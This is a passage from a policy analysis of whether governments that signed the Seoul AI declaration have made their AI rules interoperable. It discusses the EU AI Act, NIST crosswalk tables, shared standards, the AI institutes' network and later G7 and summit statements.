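Christoph and Iradukunda are closer than they first appear. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception if the EU eventually requires changes to the model and specifies them early enough. Their remaining disagreement depends on how easily a developer can vary its safeguards by country. If Calloway trains its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, the model will refuse them in every country. If Calloway relies on a separate filter that screens answers, it could switch the filter off outside Europe. Iradukunda seems right about safeguards trained into the model, and Christoph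 about separate filters and most paperwork. Christoph's view looks stronger for a product like Fernleigh's, where much of the EU's burden is documentation.

The code's reach is also limited because it binds only the companies that sign it. The European Union removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity, reasoning that they have "limited legal effect". Even if every developer followed the code worldwide, the safeguards would match but the thresholds, filings and incident definitions would still differ.

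Governments have copied the AI Act less than its supporters hoped. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, named Peru as the standout and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has since lapsed, and Brazil's was still in committee in July 2026. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, concluded that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another. South Korea fits this description fairly well. Like the EU, it has risk categories and a compute threshold, but it set its own threshold and much smaller fines.

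### Did the Declaration change any of these laws?

The EU AI Act can't have come from the Seoul summit. Siegmann and Anderljung were already analysing the proposed Act in 2022, and the final text is dated 13 June 2024, three weeks after the leaders met. Singapore published its framework for generative AI nine days after the summit, also too soon for the Declaration to have influenced it much.

The EU gave domestic reasons in the 2026 regulation that loosened its timetable: late technical standards, late appointment of national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than expected. The regulation mentions inconsistent rules only among the EU's own member states. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* also cites the new Commission's focus on competitiveness and the pull of lighter American regulation. If that is right, US policy influenced European rules through competition for business rather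 than any effort to make the two compatible. The delay also widened one gap, because South Korea's duties on hiring software now start well before the EU's.

If the Declaration shaped any signatory's law, it was most likely South Korea's. The country co-hosted the summit and enacted its AI Basic Act eight months later. However, the Act largely aims to promote the country's AI industry, and the provisions it shares with other signatories' rules resemble the EU's earlier law more than anything in the Declaration. Officials may have compared drafts in private, but there is no public evidence that the Declaration changed any particular provision.

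In North America, domestic politics moved the rules away from a common approach. A new US administration revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety, and Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. The clearest alignment there was between New York and California, two US states that had no part in the Declaration. New York amended its RAISE Act to adopt California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers can apply one definition in both states.

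## Do the signatory governments still pursue interoperability?

Some of their agencies still do. Standards bodies and AI institutes in the signatory countries have kept matching voluntary frameworks and test methods since the Seoul summit, and American officials have continued this work under President Trump. Political leaders have become less explicit about it. G7 ministers did not mention interoperable AI governance in their statements of December 2025 and May 2026, although in the second they asked for "coherence" and "comparability", which are closely related goals.

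### Crosswalks between voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is central to the work of matching AI frameworks to one another. In January 2023 it issued the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides an organisation's handling of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists tables that match its guidance to other frameworks. Five of them cover guidance from another Seoul signatory.

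| Date | Signatory | Document matched to NIST's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Singapore | AI Verify testing framework |
| April 2024 | Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (terminology) |
| September 2024 | Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (concepts) |
| December 2024 | South Korea | Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI |
| May 2025 | Singapore | AI Verify, for generative AI |

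The first two predate the Declaration, so the Seoul leaders recognised the importance of work their officials had already begun. The last came four months after Trump returned to office. The list has no table for British, Canadian or Australian guidance, and its only entry on the EU AI Act is a January 2023 comparison with the proposed text. South Korea's entry covers a guidebook, not the AI Basic Act.

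NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, the September 2024 table, compares the American and Japanese guidance on 39 topics. One topic is decommissioning, or taking an AI system out of use. The American guide emphasises procedures and responsibilities for doing this safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on giving stakeholders the necessary information after the service ends.

Suppose Fernleigh sells its hiring tool in the United States and Japan and decides to withdraw it. Its staff can see from the table that a shutdown plan written for the American guide may include too little about informing employers and applicants in Japan. The table doesn't show how soon to inform people, how much to disclose, or whether a Japanese official would accept the American plan as evidence.

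The table's entry for 33 of the 39 topics is "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means there are no major conceptual differences, not that the texts are the same. Privacy, for example, is one of the 33, even though according to NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, the April 2024 table of terms, the Japanese guidelines define neither privacy nor explainability.

The Singapore tables give less detail. NIST (2023) listed American outcomes beside reference numbers from AI Verify, and NIST (2025) listed reference numbers on both sides, with no comment on how closely the items match. In *Explaining the Crosswalk*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, noted two further limits of the 2023 table. Officials did not map AI Verify's technical tests, because the American framework has no matching toolkit, and AI Verify sets no pass mark. Fernleigh could show an American client its fairness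 score, but the client would have to decide whether the score was good enough.

Officials have made larger claims for these tables. Singapore's digital ministry announced in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* that interoperability between the two countries' frameworks "was achieved" through the first table. The AI Verify Foundation, which oversees the Singaporean toolkit, said the 2025 table would help businesses meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries", although both frameworks are voluntary. The tables are real cooperation between governments, but they reach only the second degree on the working scale, crosswalks.

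### Shared standards

If eight regimes each matched their rules to one common international standard, they would need only eight tables, rather than the 28 needed to match every pair. The main candidates come from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that work jointly on AI. In August 2025 INCITS, an American standards committee, supplied tables matching NIST's framework to the ISO/IEC standards on AI risk management and on assessing an AI system's impact. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, for example, matches the framework's section on accountability to the standard's clauses on allocating responsibilities and approving assessments.

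Shared standards connect laws only if lawmakers and regulators use them. Hiroki Habuka, writing for CSIS in 2023, warned that businesses would still face inconsistent rules unless governments aligned the standards with their regulations and liability systems. This can be slow. Late technical standards were one reason the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI.

Habuka also noticed that governments mean different things by "risk-based", the term the Seoul leaders later attached to interoperability. The EU classifies systems by their use, while NIST's framework bases risk on how severe a harm would be and how likely it is in each case. Fernleigh's tool is high-risk in the EU because it ranks job applicants. Under the American approach, a firm that used it only to order a shortlist of ten, with a manager reading every application, might reasonably rate the risk as low. A common standard could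 help Fernleigh document both judgments, but it wouldn't remove the difference between them.

### The institute network

The AI safety institutes' network grew out of the Statement of Intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration. Its members launched it six months later, at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, so the network covers all eight of the signatories' legal regimes.

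In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presented the change as a renewed focus on measurement. The US had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, and the network's new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, though the members did not give that reason.

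The members have made some progress on methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in February 2026, listed eight areas of agreement. For example, evaluators should define what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report uncertainty. The members and the companies they consulted had not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be, which matters for interoperability because a standard report would be the easiest thing for a regulator in another country to reuse.

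Before meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members completed their first best-practice document, for outside organisations that test AI models. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to generate and score a model's answers so that evaluations are comparable. These details can change a result a great deal. If one institute gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task and another gives it ten, the second will probably rate the model as more dangerous. The guidance builds on a NIST document, further evidence that American technical staff remain involved.

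Governments that agree on a model's test results could still treat its developer differently, because comparable tests do not change their laws. If British, Korean and EU testers all found that Calloway's chatbot model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, the EU's AI Office could use the finding to enforce the duties on models with systemic risk. South Korea's ministry could consider it only if the model met the conditions in Korean law, and Britain's institute has no statutory power to act on it.

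### From Paris to New Delhi

The summits that followed Seoul moved away from its agenda. Neither the US nor Britain signed the joint statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President J.D. Vance used the summit to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as the White House's science and technology director later put it.

That official, Kratsios (2026), set out the American position more fully in New Delhi a year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that governance must be "local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He said that international bodies foster fear, and that centralising control for the sake of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also argued that policy focused on speculative risks protects established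 companies and shuts developing countries out. He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses, made by updating existing ones.

The concern behind this is reasonable, because governments that adopt a common rulebook also adopt its mistakes. Faveri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem even though they argue for interoperability. They write that rule-makers who copy existing rules simplify matters for companies but entrench those rules.

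Kratsios's speech doesn't contradict the Seoul sentence on interoperability, because connecting national rules requires no global regulator. NIST and Singapore produced their tables without either government giving up authority. Interoperability is arguably the natural policy for a government that wants local rules and also wants its companies to sell abroad.

Kratsios's remarks are in tension with other parts of the declaration. The Seoul leaders wanted stronger cooperation through bodies including the United Nations, whereas Kratsios singled out the UN's dialogue on AI governance for criticism. He also used "interoperable" in a different sense, to describe an AI "ecosystem" in which American technology works with other countries' data and languages. A Japanese ministry could run American models on Japanese servers with no technical difficulty even if the two countries' rules had nothing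 in common. In the same speech he announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, but said that industry would lead it.

The US then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported that 89 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including Britain, and a later count was slightly higher. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) noted that the text refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggested that Washington may be open to cooperation on those terms. That seems right, and the Seoul Declaration meets those terms too. But endorsing a text that imposes no duties requires very little of a government, so the signature is weak evidence that the US will adjust any rules.

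### What the G7 has said since Apulia

In June 2024 the G7 leaders promised in Apulia to "step up our efforts" on interoperability. A year later in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders (2025) opened their statement on AI with the need to "better drive innovation and adoption". That December in Montréal, the G7's technology ministers (2025) supported "sector-specific and risk-based approaches" to trust in AI and encouraged deeper cooperation. They applied the word "interoperable" only to privacy-enhancing technologies, tools for using data without exposing personal details.

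The G7 ministers came closer to the old aim of interoperability in Paris on 29 May 2026. They praised the revised HAIP reporting framework as a platform for "coherence" in how risks are assessed and reported, and promised to begin discussions on the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" during France's presidency, which ends with the year (G7 ministers, 2026). The US joined this statement three months after Kratsios's speech, so his rejection of global governance evidently doesn't rule out comparing national approaches. Starting a discussion about comparability is a smaller promise than the one made in Apulia, because officials can compare two frameworks and find them incompatible.

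At the Evian summit in June 2026, the G7 leaders' economic statement asked finance ministers, central bankers and cybersecurity experts to examine frontier AI, but did not mention connecting governance frameworks. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reported that the leaders also agreed on "common standards" for methods of assessing AI models. This continues the institutes' approach, in which governments align their tests but keep their own laws.

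By then, access to models had become more urgent. According to Bitter, three days before the summit the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. Compatible paperwork is of limited use to the other members if the US government can withdraw the models. The US will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, which will give it more say over whether interoperability returns to the agenda.

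### Convergence through practice, or no convergence

Japan has remained the most consistent advocate of connecting different systems. At the May 2026 meeting, its representative called for more countries to join the HAIP Friends Group and more companies to join the reporting scheme, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's communications ministry (MIC). The OECD likewise presents HAIP as a way to make approaches more consistent without replacing national rules. This approach suits Japan, which relies on guidance and would have to change a good deal to match the EU.

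The economic case for interoperability is that a company selling in several countries often can't tell which frameworks apply to it or whom to hire to check its compliance. Faveri and colleagues argue that consistent rules would lower barriers for new firms and make it harder for multinationals to look for the weakest regulator. Google's philanthropic arm funded their report, and Google would benefit from lower compliance costs, but the argument probably applies more strongly to a small company like Fernleigh.

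There is disagreement over whether any of this will change the rules. Hodes (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. The crosswalks and the institutes' guidance fit the early part of this account.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is much more sceptical. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), he says there "isn't any forcing function" for global coordination, because companies in the US, and to a lesser extent China, build nearly all the most advanced systems. In work that Schwab and colleagues summarise, he also argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over AI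 development as a strategic necessity, and that enforcing the EU's rules against frontier developers is politically fragile. Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told Perrigo that full global consensus was "a far cry from reality".

Two governments can connect their rules without a consensus of 90, so Wilkinson's point does less damage to the case for interoperability than it might seem to. Leicht's point is harder to dismiss in the case of a developer like Calloway, because the US has little reason to adapt its policy to countries that depend on its models. But he also concludes that governments without frontier developers should focus on how companies deploy AI. Those governments have more leverage over deployment. Fernleigh must follow EU law to sell its hiring tool in Germany, regardless of who built the underlying model, and South Korea wants similar safeguards from it.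 Convergence through practice therefore looks more likely for products like Fernleigh's than for frontier models, though it would still need a regulator willing to rely on evidence prepared for another country.
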